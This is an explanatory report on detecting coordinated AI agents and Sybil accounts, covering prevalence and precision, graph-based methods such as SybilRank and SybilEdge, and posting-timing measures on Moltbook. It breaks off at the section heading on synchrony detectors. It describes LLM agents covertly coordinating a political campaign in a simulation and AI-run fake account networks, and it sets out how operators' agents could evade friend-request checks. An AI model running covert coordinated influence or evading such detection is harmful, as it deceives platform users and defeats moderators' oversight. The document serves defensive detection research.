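# Detecting Coordinated AI Agents by Combining Weak Behavioral Signals

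## What a coordinated group is and why one signal is not enough

Detecting coordination means using the visible behavior of accounts or AI agents to work out which of them act together while appearing separate. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, date the surge of research to 2018, when Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Most of the methods developed since then target fake accounts and bot networks on social media. An AI agent is a system that acts on its own over many steps, through an account or inside a deployment. Agents make coordination harder to detect because one operator (the person or organization that runs them) can run many of them cheaply and have each write in its own voice.

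*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulated social network of 50 agents, each running on a language model. Forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to a political candidate and half opposed. The other ten had instructions to promote the candidate and to spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. In the loosest version of the experiment, none of the ten knew who the other nine were. Someone looking at just one of them would see a user who praises a candidate, repeats a hashtag and re-shares like-minded posts, as a sincere supporter also does.

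The ten agents look less ordinary when compared with one another. Their posts averaged 0.89 in similarity to one another, where 1 means identical in meaning, against 0.62 for the ordinary agents, and 82% of their re-shares went to posts from within the group. That share rose to 96% when the researchers told the ten who their teammates were, and was 94% when they also held a private strategy discussion every five rounds. The gap in similarity probably makes detection look easier than it is. The ordinary agents came from two opposed camps while the ten all argued one side, so some of the gap reflects political views rather than coordination. Comparing the ten with the twenty sincere sympathizers would have been a harder test.

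### What makes a group coordinated

Mannocci and colleagues start from a 1988 definition, which treats coordination as the extra information processing that several connected actors must do to pursue goals, but that a single actor with the same goals would not have to do. They draw three requirements from it: two or more actors, activities, and goals. In the simulation, these are the ten agents, their posts and re-shares, and the candidate's success. Actors can misrepresent themselves and usually hide their goals, but their activities leave a record, so most detection methods analyze activities and infer the rest.

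Here, a coordinated group means two or more agents whose actions depend on one another, or on a shared plan, in pursuit of a goal. The ten agents that did not know their teammates qualify because they shared a plan, which was in their instructions. If the researchers had changed those instructions, all ten would have changed course. Strangers posting about the same earthquake have no such plan, even if their posts look alike.

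Detectors measure similarity between accounts; none observes dependence directly. Working definitions in the research literature reflect this, with one describing coordination as "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" and another as a "surprising lack of independence." Both rely on an expectation of how alike independent accounts would be, which researchers have mostly not written down. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) conclude in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that the field still lacks a formal, statistically grounded definition, and Mannocci and colleagues say the same.

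Platforms use narrower definitions because they need rules they can enforce. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers deception by a network of fake accounts, pages or groups under common control. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for particularly sophisticated cases, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. It no longer requires that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. TikTok's 2023 definition of covert influence operations is likewise based on networks of accounts that mislead people. Twitter's 2021 definition of "coordinated harmful activity" is based on harm and does not mention fake accounts.

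These differences affect whether a platform acts on a campaign. In June 2020, teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away, which inflated the expected attendance and left rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on such a campaign under its rule, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook users. Google and Twitter treated Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence operation and removed its accounts, but Reddit considered it low-quality, one-sided content that broke no rule.

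### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Coordinated groups are hard to define partly because people confuse four questions: whether an account is automated, whether it is a Sybil (one of many accounts that a single party secretly controls), whether it is coordinated with others, and whether the coordination is harmful. For the ten simulated agents, the answer to all four is arguably yes, so they are a clear example but a poor guide to other cases.

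There is little evidence that automation is a sign of coordination, though it is the sign people most often assume. Three studies used Botometer, a tool that until 2023 scored Twitter accounts by how bot-like they appeared. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found automation almost completely uncorrelated with coordination. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) scored about 28,900 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19 and found no significant difference between coordinated accounts and comparison samples. Many of the bots it did find were harmless, openly automated accounts sharing papers and science news. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) did find that coordinated accounts were more likely to score high, but in two of three cases most of them still scored as human. Inaccurate scores pull any real correlation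 toward zero, so the three results may understate the link, but they still rule out using a bot detector as a coordination detector.

Accounts under common control may not push the same message, or coordinate at all. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, summarizes a New York Times investigation of IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that used AI agents to operate roughly 1,000 fake accounts. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. (IntelEye says it was doing defensive research and does not run influence campaigns.) A detector that looks for accounts pushing the same position would have put these in two opposing groups, though one company owned both. The co-founder also said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational. The other 9,000 were also Sybils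 because they had the same owner, but they were inactive and so did not coordinate with any other accounts.

The Tulsa teenagers, by contrast, were real people using their own accounts, and they were plainly coordinated. People disagree about whether they did harm, and such disagreement is common. Some participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from government surveillance while they organized, which Mannocci and colleagues class as inauthentic but largely harmless. Organized hate groups that post openly under their own names are authentic and harmful. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) add the example of bots that together amplify sound public health information. They treat covertness as a further question because open disclosure usually lets users put the activity in context. Intent is usually impossible to verify directly, so they recommend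 accumulating evidence rather than relying on any single indicator.

### Three settings

How many of the four questions an observer can answer depends on where the agents are.

On a public platform such as Facebook or X, people and agents mix, and an outsider sees only public actions. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found some form of generative AI in every coordinated network it disclosed. One of those networks, which targeted the EU and Ukraine, had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 pages and 4 Instagram accounts, with about 1,300 accounts following at least one of the pages. Repeated text used to reveal such groups. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm partly by its ability to coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content, which removes that clue. In its discussion of scams, Meta reports that the most useful signals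 are often behavioral, since a dormant fake account has no content to classify.

On a platform built for AI agents, automation is expected and one person routinely runs dozens of accounts, so neither is suspicious. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) describes Moltbook as a Reddit-like forum designed primarily for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. About 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each, according to an investigation by the security firm Wiz cited in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented during the period the researchers observed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents that human owners write the configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also reports that people bypassed the platform's agent verification to run high-volume spam, so an apparent agent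 may be a human.

The remaining setting is a deployment whose operator holds the logs, such as a company that runs several hundred agents on its own systems. The operator controls the agents, so it already knows who is behind them. It can also read their messages and sometimes the reasons they give for their actions. In the simulation's logs, one agent explained a re-share by writing that the post "strongly supports my teammate's message and aligns with our shared campaign objectives". An outside observer of a public platform would not see that explanation, but such explanations help the operator only to the extent that they give the agents' real reasons. The operator still has to find out whether its agents coordinate in ways it did not set up, and whether that coordination does damage.

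### Measuring a detector

A weak signal is an observation that is only somewhat more likely if the actors are coordinated than if they are independent. For example, two accounts might share the same link within a minute. A detector turns one or more signals into a score and flags accounts that score above a threshold.

Several numbers describe how well it does this. The detection rate is the share of coordinated accounts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of uncoordinated accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are in fact coordinated, and it is the number a moderator with a list of suspects most needs. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random coordinated account above a random uncoordinated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. (The letters stand for "area under the curve"; the curve, known as ROC, plots the detection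 rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

Two further quantities are both called the "base rate" and are often confused. Prevalence is the share of accounts under review that are coordinated, and the human base rate is the share of ordinary people who show a given behavior. Suppose that 5% of ordinary users post at three in the morning. A detector that flags everyone who posts at that hour will then have a false-positive rate of 5%. We can't infer from this rate how many accounts on the platform are coordinated. If an agent is built to post at human hours, this detector may miss it, but the prevalence stays the same because the agent is still coordinated.

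### How prevalence limits precision

Even a test that catches 99% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others can flag mostly uncoordinated accounts when coordination is rare. If one in 1,000 of a million accounts is coordinated, the test flags 990 of the 1,000 coordinated accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Only about 9% of the 10,980 flagged accounts are coordinated.

In general, with prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

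precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies the same test to a million accounts at different prevalences.

| Prevalence | Coordinated accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The AUC is 0.99 in every row. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing in 2015 that precision changes with prevalence while ROC summaries do not, so a moderator cannot infer from a published AUC, however high, what share of the list will be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example of a defense that stops 90% of attacks. With attacks at 1% of interactions and false alarms on 1% of benign ones, precision is 47.6%. If attacks fall tenfold to 0.1%, the false-alarm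 rate must also fall tenfold, to 0.1%, just to keep precision about the same, at 47.4%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the security field still had no clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be. With one account in 1,000 coordinated, the test above could wrongly flag no more than about one uncoordinated account in 9,000 if it were to reach 90% precision.

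A case on X suggests that one in 1,000 is a realistic figure for a single campaign. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported in August 2026 that the company had identified 200,000 bot accounts, of which 200 were posting against AI data centers. So even inside a known bot farm, only one account in 1,000 was pushing that theme. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the last quarter of 2025, but most fake accounts have nothing to do with any particular campaign. In the simulation, ten of the 50 agents belong to the campaign, a prevalence of 20%. The same test would have a precision of 96% at that prevalence, but a detector tuned there would be much less precise on a real platform.

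Measuring prevalence with the detector itself does not solve the problem. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) points out that Botometer's scores already assume a bot prevalence of roughly 50% in one version and 15% in another. Moving the threshold amounts to changing that assumption. Researchers who counted high-scoring accounts to learn how many bots there were had therefore already assumed part of the answer.

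Many methods for detecting coordination, including that of Iannucci and colleagues, test pairs of accounts, and coordinated pairs are much rarer than coordinated accounts. If the 1,000 coordinated accounts in the example form one group, they make up about 500,000 of the roughly 500 billion pairs in the population, or one pair in a million, compared with one account in 1,000. A 1% false-positive rate would therefore flag about five billion innocent pairs. Pairwise methods are usable only because the true pairs all connect the same 1,000 accounts, while chance matches should be scattered across the population.

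The 99% test is still useful. It raises the chance that a given account is coordinated from 0.1% to 9%, which is a good reason to look more closely. The test multiplies the odds of coordination by 99, and this factor, called the likelihood ratio, makes it possible to combine several signals. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues that the precision needed depends on what happens after a flag. More false alarms are acceptable if a flag leads to a callback before a large transfer than if it blocks routine calls. Similarly, queuing an uncoordinated account for review does little harm, but removing every flagged account would shut out about ten uncoordinated users for each coordinated one. With any one of the much weaker signals that investigators usually have, that ratio would be even worse.

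## Graph signals: finding a group by its connections

An operator controls what its fake accounts say and when they post, but not who accepts their friend requests. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, give this as the main reason to study connections. Generative AI can produce convincing profiles and posts, but a link to a genuine person needs that person's consent.

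One party can link its Sybils to each other with almost no effort, since it controls both ends. If genuine people mostly reject links from Sybils, the network splits into a genuine region and a Sybil region, joined by only a few attack edges (links between a Sybil and a genuine account). Sybil defenses look for that split. They detect common control rather than coordination itself, so they would not flag the Tulsa teenagers, who used their own accounts and had ordinary friends.

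### Random walks and the early defenses

A random walk starts at one account and moves at each step to a random friend. After enough steps, the chance of being at a given account depends only on how many friends it has, not on where the walk started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. A network is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts, *n*. For a million accounts, log₂ *n* is about 20, so a few dozen steps might be enough.

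Attack edges are the only links between genuine accounts and Sybils, so if there are few of them, a short random walk from a genuine account will probably end at another genuine account. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) used this to let accounts judge one another without a central authority. *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, explains SybilLimit's test. Two accounts each run many short walks and record the last link of each walk. If each runs about √*m* walks in a network with *m* links, two genuine accounts have a 63% chance of recording at least one link in common, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. More walks bring the chance close to 100%. A Sybil's walks mostly end among other Sybils, so its list rarely overlaps with a genuine account's.

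In a network of *n* accounts with *g* attack edges, SybilGuard accepts at most on the order of *g*√*n* log *n* Sybils and SybilLimit *g* log *n*, according to a comparison in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2018). For a million accounts, ignoring constants, that is about 20,000 Sybils per attack edge for SybilGuard and 20 for SybilLimit.

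Simpler features of a network are much easier to fake than conductance, the number of links that leave a group relative to the group's total number of friendships. Alvisi and colleagues imagine an attacker who builds a Sybil region as an exact copy of the genuine one. The distribution of friend counts then looks normal even with no attack edges, and with a single attack edge, the longest distance between two accounts no more than doubles. But to keep conductance at a normal level, the attacker needs a number of attack edges that grows with the size of the network. Conductance also governs how fast a random walk mixes, which is why this family of defenses uses random walks.

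### How SybilRank works

SybilRank is a version for platforms, which can see the whole network. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Staff inspect a few accounts in each community of the network and keep those they confirm as genuine. These trusted seeds share all of the trust at the start.
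2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and collects what they send. The trust of account *v* after round *i* is *T*ᵢ(*v*) = Σ *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*), where the sum runs over *v*'s friends *u*, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends *u* has.
3. The rounds stop after about log *n*. By then trust has spread through the genuine region, but little of it has crossed the attack edges. With many more rounds, the Sybils would catch up.
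4. The platform divides each account's trust by its number of friends, since popular accounts would otherwise score higher just for being popular.
5. It ranks all accounts by the result, and staff inspect them from the bottom up.

Dividing by the number of friends makes an account's score in each round the average of its friends' scores from the round before. An account with mostly low-scoring friends therefore keeps a low score.

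If the genuine region is fast mixing and the attacker places *g* attack edges at random, at most on the order of *g* log *n* Sybils can outrank genuine accounts. This bound does not depend on the total number of Sybils, so an operator with ten attack edges gains little by creating a million more accounts.

This example uses a network of six accounts. A, B and C are genuine and all friends with one another. X, Y and Z are Sybils, also all linked to one another, and one attack edge joins C to X. The only seed is A, which starts with a trust of 1. Since log₂ 6 is about 2.6, SybilRank would run three rounds.

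| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Score (round 3 ÷ friends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.116 |
| X (Sybil) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Y (Sybil) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Z (Sybil) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

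Every genuine account scores at least 0.083, and every Sybil scores 0.028. If the rounds continued indefinitely, all six scores would approach 0.071, so the gap exists only because the process stops early.

If we now add an attack edge from A to Y and another from B to Z, everyone has three friends. After three rounds, Y, a Sybil, ranks first with 0.086. B and C follow with 0.074, then X and Z with 0.037, and A, the seed, is last with 0.025. Some of this disorder arises because the network is so small that trust moves back and forth between rounds. Stopping after two rounds puts A first, but X and Z still outrank B and C. The ranking fails even though each Sybil has only one genuine friend and two Sybil friends.

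### Tuenti and Renren

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the complete friendship network of Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million users. They checked 2,000 accounts at the very bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. Samples from higher up suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. They estimated that staff would need 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with the ranking and 10,300 hours with user reports.

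Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many genuine users. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so the result shows that the list was precise, but not what share of all fakes it contained.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) had found a very different pattern a year earlier on Renren, then the largest social network in China with 120 million users. The study examined about 660,000 Sybils that Renren had banned. Between 70% and 80% of them (the paper gives both figures) had no link to any other Sybil. The largest connected group of Sybils had 63,541 members, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges. That is about 155 attack edges per Sybil and 73 per link inside the group.

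Even the links inside the group look mostly accidental. Timestamps show Sybil links scattered almost at random through each account's history, whereas attackers who wanted those links to make the accounts look genuine would have created them first and approached strangers afterwards. Yang and colleagues looked at three commercial tools for running Sybils on Renren. The tools find popular users and send them requests. A successful Sybil becomes popular, so the tools sometimes pick one by mistake, and Sybils accept nearly every request they receive.

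The study covers only the Sybils that Renren caught. Sybils that linked to one another and behaved less conspicuously may have escaped detection, in which case the study overstates how isolated Sybils are. But Renren had caught most of the 660,000 with spam thresholds, keyword filters and user reports, none of which look for isolated accounts, so this probably does not explain a difference as large as that between 73 and 1.

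### Does SybilRank need Sybils to cluster?

Cao and colleagues responded to the Renren results by saying that SybilRank needs the number of attack edges to be small, and that how densely Sybils link to one another matters little. They added that Tuenti was invitation-only, so every new fake had at least one link, to whoever invited it, and that Tuenti's fakes did form dense connections.

They are right about what the bound requires, but Renren fails that requirement too. For its largest Sybil group, *g* is 9.8 million. Even without the logarithm, and with a constant of 1, the bound would allow 9.8 million Sybils to outrank genuine accounts. The group has only 63,541, so the bound rules nothing out. The averaging rule would rank the isolated majority among genuine accounts, because a Sybil whose friends are all genuine gets an average of genuine people's scores.

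Simulations gave similar results. When Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 Sybils to a sample of Facebook's network with 1,500 attack edges (0.3 per Sybil, compared with 155 on Renren), SybilRank's AUC fell to 0.70. Alvisi and colleagues imitated the Renren attack by adding isolated Sybils, each with about 13 genuine friends, to another Facebook network. They tested five methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit but not SybilRank, and all five did worse than chance, with AUCs from 0.34 to 0.49.

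So the two field results are compatible. SybilRank worked on Tuenti because many fakes there had few genuine friends, and it stopped working at the point in the ranking where fakes had more genuine friends.

The other assumption, fast mixing, is also disputed. Alvisi and colleagues review measurements showing that social networks mix more slowly than the theory requires, because they consist of tight communities with few links between them. A genuine community, such as a remote village, can therefore be hard to distinguish from a Sybil region using a random walk that starts outside it. SybilRank addresses this by placing seeds in every large community. Alvisi and colleagues prefer the smaller goal of letting a trusted account list nearby accounts that are probably genuine, without trying to classify everyone.

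Yang and colleagues point out that mixing is slow in networks where links reflect strong real-world trust, such as co-authorship of scientific papers. An attacker would also find those links the hardest to get. If a platform restricts the analysis to strong ties, as Cao and colleagues suggest, it will have fewer attack edges but may cut genuine communities off from one another.

### Renren's own detector

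Yang and colleagues also built a detector that ignores whether Sybils cluster and looks at how each account makes friends. They started from 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 genuine accounts that volunteers had checked by hand, and found large differences in three measures:

- **Request rate.** Sybils sent far more friend requests. A limit of 40 an hour would catch about 70% of them without flagging any genuine account in the sample.
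- **Acceptance rate.** People accepted 79% of genuine users' requests on average, but only 26% of Sybils' requests.
- **Clustering coefficient.** This is the share of possible friendships among a user's friends that actually exist, computed here on the first 50 friends. It averaged 0.0386 for genuine users and 0.0006 for Sybils, which befriend strangers who do not know one another.

Sybils also accepted almost every request they received, but they received so few that waiting for this evidence would have delayed detection.

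The detector flagged accounts that sent more than 20 requests in the measured period, had fewer than half of them accepted, and had a clustering coefficient below 0.01. It caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine accounts. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning classifier, did about equally well (99.0% and 0.7%). Renren deployed a version with self-adjusting thresholds in August 2010 and had used it to ban about 100,000 accounts by February 2011.

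Those error rates probably make the detector look better than it is. Renren's existing tools had found the 1,000 Sybils in the first place, so the test provides little evidence about Sybils unlike them. Half of the test accounts were also Sybils, a far higher share than on any real platform. The evidence from deployment is indirect. Complaints amounted to about 1.5% of bans, and nearly half of the complaints came from people trying to recover actual Sybils. Yang and colleagues treat the complaint rate as an upper limit on the rate of mistaken bans, but some people who lose an account by mistake never complain.

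A patient operator can also get around all three checks. Its agents can send requests slowly and approach friends of friends, or more generally learn to build networks shaped like people's. They can also befriend one another to raise their acceptance rate. Alvisi and colleagues calculate that if genuine people accept a share *p* of Sybils' requests and the platform flags accounts whose acceptance rate is below *T*, a Sybil needs (*T* − *p*)/(1 − *T*) links to other Sybils for every request it sends to a genuine person.

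With *p* at 10% and *T* at 50%, this comes to eight Sybil links per attack edge. The acceptance check would then push Sybils into the clusters that SybilRank can find, and the two weak defenses would work better together than either does alone. But the effect depends heavily on *p*. At the 26% acceptance rate that Sybils achieved on Renren, they would need fewer than two Sybil links per attack edge, and AI agents would need none if half of the recipients accepted their requests.

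### Repairs to the graph methods

Later systems are mostly designed on the assumption that Sybils will get many genuine friends, and they use other data the platform has. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) tries to predict which genuine users have accepted a fake account's friend request. It calls these users victims and argues that they are easier to recognize than fakes because the attacker does not control their behavior. Its classifier uses simple facts such as a user's number of friends and the time since the last profile update. It was only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.70 on Facebook data and 0.76 on Tuenti data.

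Íntegro then reduces the weight of every link that touches a likely victim and runs SybilRank on the weighted network. A link has a weight of 1 if neither end has more than a 50% chance of being a victim, and a weight of 0.1 if one end has a 95% chance. Less trust then reaches the Sybils, and the bound depends on the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number.

At Tuenti in 2014, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. In the earlier deployment, close to 100% of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest had been fake. The deployments used different snapshots of the network, so SybilRank's drop does not measure how much attackers had adapted, although some fake accounts had more than 300 friends by 2014.

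It is less clear that Íntegro would have helped on Renren. In the larger of Íntegro's two simulated attacks, each fake account had about 12 attack edges but also about 24 links to other fakes. An isolated Sybil with many genuine friends would still receive an average of their scores, though Íntegro would weight it. Íntegro also ranks accounts poorly if the attacker befriends the trusted seeds.

SybilEdge, which Facebook researchers tested on new accounts, drops the idea of regions altogether. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, observe that people differ in how well they recognize fakes. Some Facebook users are eight times as likely to accept a genuine user's request as a fake's, and others accept everyone. Fakes and genuine users also approach different people. Each request therefore provides two pieces of evidence, the choice of target and the target's response, and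 SybilEdge in effect multiplies their likelihood ratios:

odds of being fake = prior odds × Π (*r*ⱼᶠ / *r*ⱼᵍ) × (*a*ⱼᶠ / *a*ⱼᵍ)

The product runs over everyone the account has sent a request to. For each person *j*, *r*ⱼᶠ and *r*ⱼᵍ are the probabilities that a fake and a genuine user would choose *j*, while *a*ⱼᶠ and *a*ⱼᵍ are the probabilities that *j* would accept each of them. If *j* declined, the probabilities of declining replace *a*ⱼᶠ and *a*ⱼᵍ. If *j* accepts everyone, *a*ⱼᶠ and *a*ⱼᵍ are equal and their ratio is 1, so a fake gains nothing from adding *j* as a friend.

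In an offline test on Facebook accounts less than a week old, SybilEdge reached an AUC of 0.91 for those that had sent more than 15 requests. Using only the responses gave 0.80, and an account's overall rejection rate, which had separated Sybils so well on Renren, generally gave less than 0.70. On the network of a single country, the best older method peaked at 0.77 and was no better than chance for accounts that had sent more than 45 requests. SybilRank tended to rank the best-connected fakes above genuine users with few friends. The true labels came from Facebook's other classifiers, so if SybilEdge caught a fake that those had missed, it would count as an error.

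Belief propagation is another way to use more labels. SybilRank uses only known genuine accounts, while SybilBelief and its successor SybilSCAR also use known Sybils. Both give every account a starting probability of being a Sybil, then repeatedly update it using its neighbors' probabilities, assuming that linked accounts are usually of the same kind. Wang and colleagues tested the three methods on a Twitter network of 41.7 million users, treating suspended accounts as Sybils. Sybils made up 0.33% of the 10,000 accounts that SybilRank rated most suspicious, compared with 77.5% for SybilBelief and 95.8% for SybilSCAR.

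These Sybils had an average of 182 attack edges, even more than on Renren, yet at least one graph method still worked. Part of the explanation is that the researchers counted two users as linked if either followed the other. Following someone on Twitter does not normally require consent, so many of these attack edges required only a click from the Sybil. SybilRank's poor result is therefore not a fair test of the idea that genuine people's consent is hard to get. SybilSCAR did well only after the researchers balanced the numbers of Sybils and genuine users in the training set. When the training set reflected their true proportions, all of the methods did worse than chance.

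### Recent work

The platform results above date from 2010 to 2020, and research has since moved toward graph neural networks. These models learn from labeled examples how to combine an account's own features with those of its neighbors, instead of following a fixed rule such as averaging. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe a branch of this work for networks in which fakes link mainly to genuine accounts, as on Renren. They also warn that some datasets label every deleted account as fake and every surviving one as genuine, although people delete their own accounts and convincing fakes survive. A flexible model trained on such data may learn which accounts a platform tends to remove rather than which accounts are fake.

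*Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) uses a graph neural network for connected vehicles, where one attacker can broadcast under many identities. It tries to trace these identities to the vehicle behind them, which is closer to finding an operator than to judging accounts one by one. In four attack scenarios, it found at least 95% of the attackers and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of normal vehicles, but it has not yet been tested on real traffic. Vehicles also offer an advantage that online accounts lack, because one vehicle's false identities all broadcast from the same place.

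*Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker unlimited links and measures the attack only by *b*, the number of genuine accounts linked to at least one Sybil. This makes sense if winning over a new person is hard but a careless person will accept a hundred Sybils as readily as one. The algorithm needs someone to check whether selected accounts are genuine, but it tolerates small, poorly connected communities that would break the fast-mixing assumption. In the simplest case, where Sybils make up a sizable share of the network, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to *b*.

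Counting people instead of links helps when Sybils share a small pool of gullible friends, but those in Renren's largest group did not. These 63,541 Sybils had reached about 6.5 million different users, so a number of checks proportional to *b* could far exceed the number of Sybils to be found.

### What is a costly link between AI agents?

All of these methods depend on an independent person who might refuse a link. Links between AI agents often lack this check. An agent instructed to follow back every follower is like the Facebook user who accepts every request, so its acceptance carries no information. On a forum like Moltbook, the same person may own the agents at both ends of a link.

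Acceptances by different agents may not be independent either. A hundred agents that run on the same model with similar instructions will tend to accept the same requests, so a message that persuades one may persuade them all. SybilEdge treats responses as independent given the sender's type, so it would count these agents' responses as a hundred pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

A link is more likely to be hard to fake if accepting it exposes an independent party to a loss. For example, an agent might pay another from its owner's budget, give it access to files, or ask a person to approve the connection. The agents must have different owners, because an operator that owns both keeps the money and can generate as many payments between them as it wants.

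Inside a company's own deployment, every agent has the same operator and there is no genuine region to protect. The company's workflow determines most links, so the informative links are those the workflow does not explain, such as repeated messages between two agents that share no task. SybilRank is of little use here, because an agent can be trustworthy when the company inspects it and join a group later. Spreading suspicion from an agent already caught, as SybilSCAR does from known Sybils, suits this setting better, provided the company first discounts the contacts the agent's job required.

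A platform can measure whether a given kind of link is hard for coordinated agents to get. It could create two sets of test agents, one working together under a single hidden owner and the other run separately by volunteers, and have both request that kind of link from the same agents. If both sets succeed equally often, the likelihood ratio for an accepted link is 1, and no algorithm can get evidence of coordination from the acceptance alone.

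## Timing signals: acting together too often

Accounts with no links to one another may still act at the same times, because one operator runs them from a few machines or has promised a customer a thousand Likes by a deadline. Using this timing as evidence requires distinguishing synchrony from rhythm. Rhythm is the pattern of one account's activity, such as posting every 30 minutes or being active at all hours. Accounts show synchrony when they repeatedly act within seconds or minutes of each other, more often than independent accounts would.

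An account's posting rhythm can be evidence that it is automated, but automation is a poor guide to coordination. In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) inspected the Italian Twitter accounts that retweeted most often per day. All were openly automated, but they were not acting together or inflating anything's popularity. Accounts can also act in step without any of them having an odd rhythm. In *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*, Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017) started with accounts that their detector, DeBot, had flagged for acting in step, and separately tested each account's own posting times for clockwork patterns. About a quarter of the accounts passed as normal.

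### Rhythm on Moltbook

On Moltbook, where automation is expected, the timing of posts might still separate agents that act on their own from agents that a person is steering. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a software framework whose "heartbeat" wakes each agent at fixed intervals to check the platform and decide whether to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reasons that an agent left alone will therefore post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments will make the intervals irregular.

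Li measures how regularly an agent posts using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Posting at perfectly even intervals scores 0, and posting at completely random moments scores about 1. Li classes agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those that score above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

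I would not put much weight on these labels, because waking regularly is different from posting regularly.

If an agent posts at a share *q* of its heartbeats, chosen at random, its coefficient is √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in ten has a coefficient of 0.95 with no human involved, and it would have to post at more than three in four to fall below 0.5. Interruptions raise the coefficient. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and had to restart sessions by hand when they hit rate limits or server problems.

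Automated activity can also come in bursts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, or one every two and a half minutes on average. Almost half of them came less than five seconds after the one before, and some pairs of comments over 500 characters long arrived within thousandths of a second. No person types like that, but the gaps are far from regular. (Li leaves comments out of the measure and uses only posts.)

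Li checks the labels mainly against a shutdown of Moltbook in early February 2026, after which every agent needed new credentials. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-steered agents came back first. Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents coming back first. The two explanations conflict, and Li had no agents known to be autonomous or human-steered to test them against.

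### How synchrony detectors work

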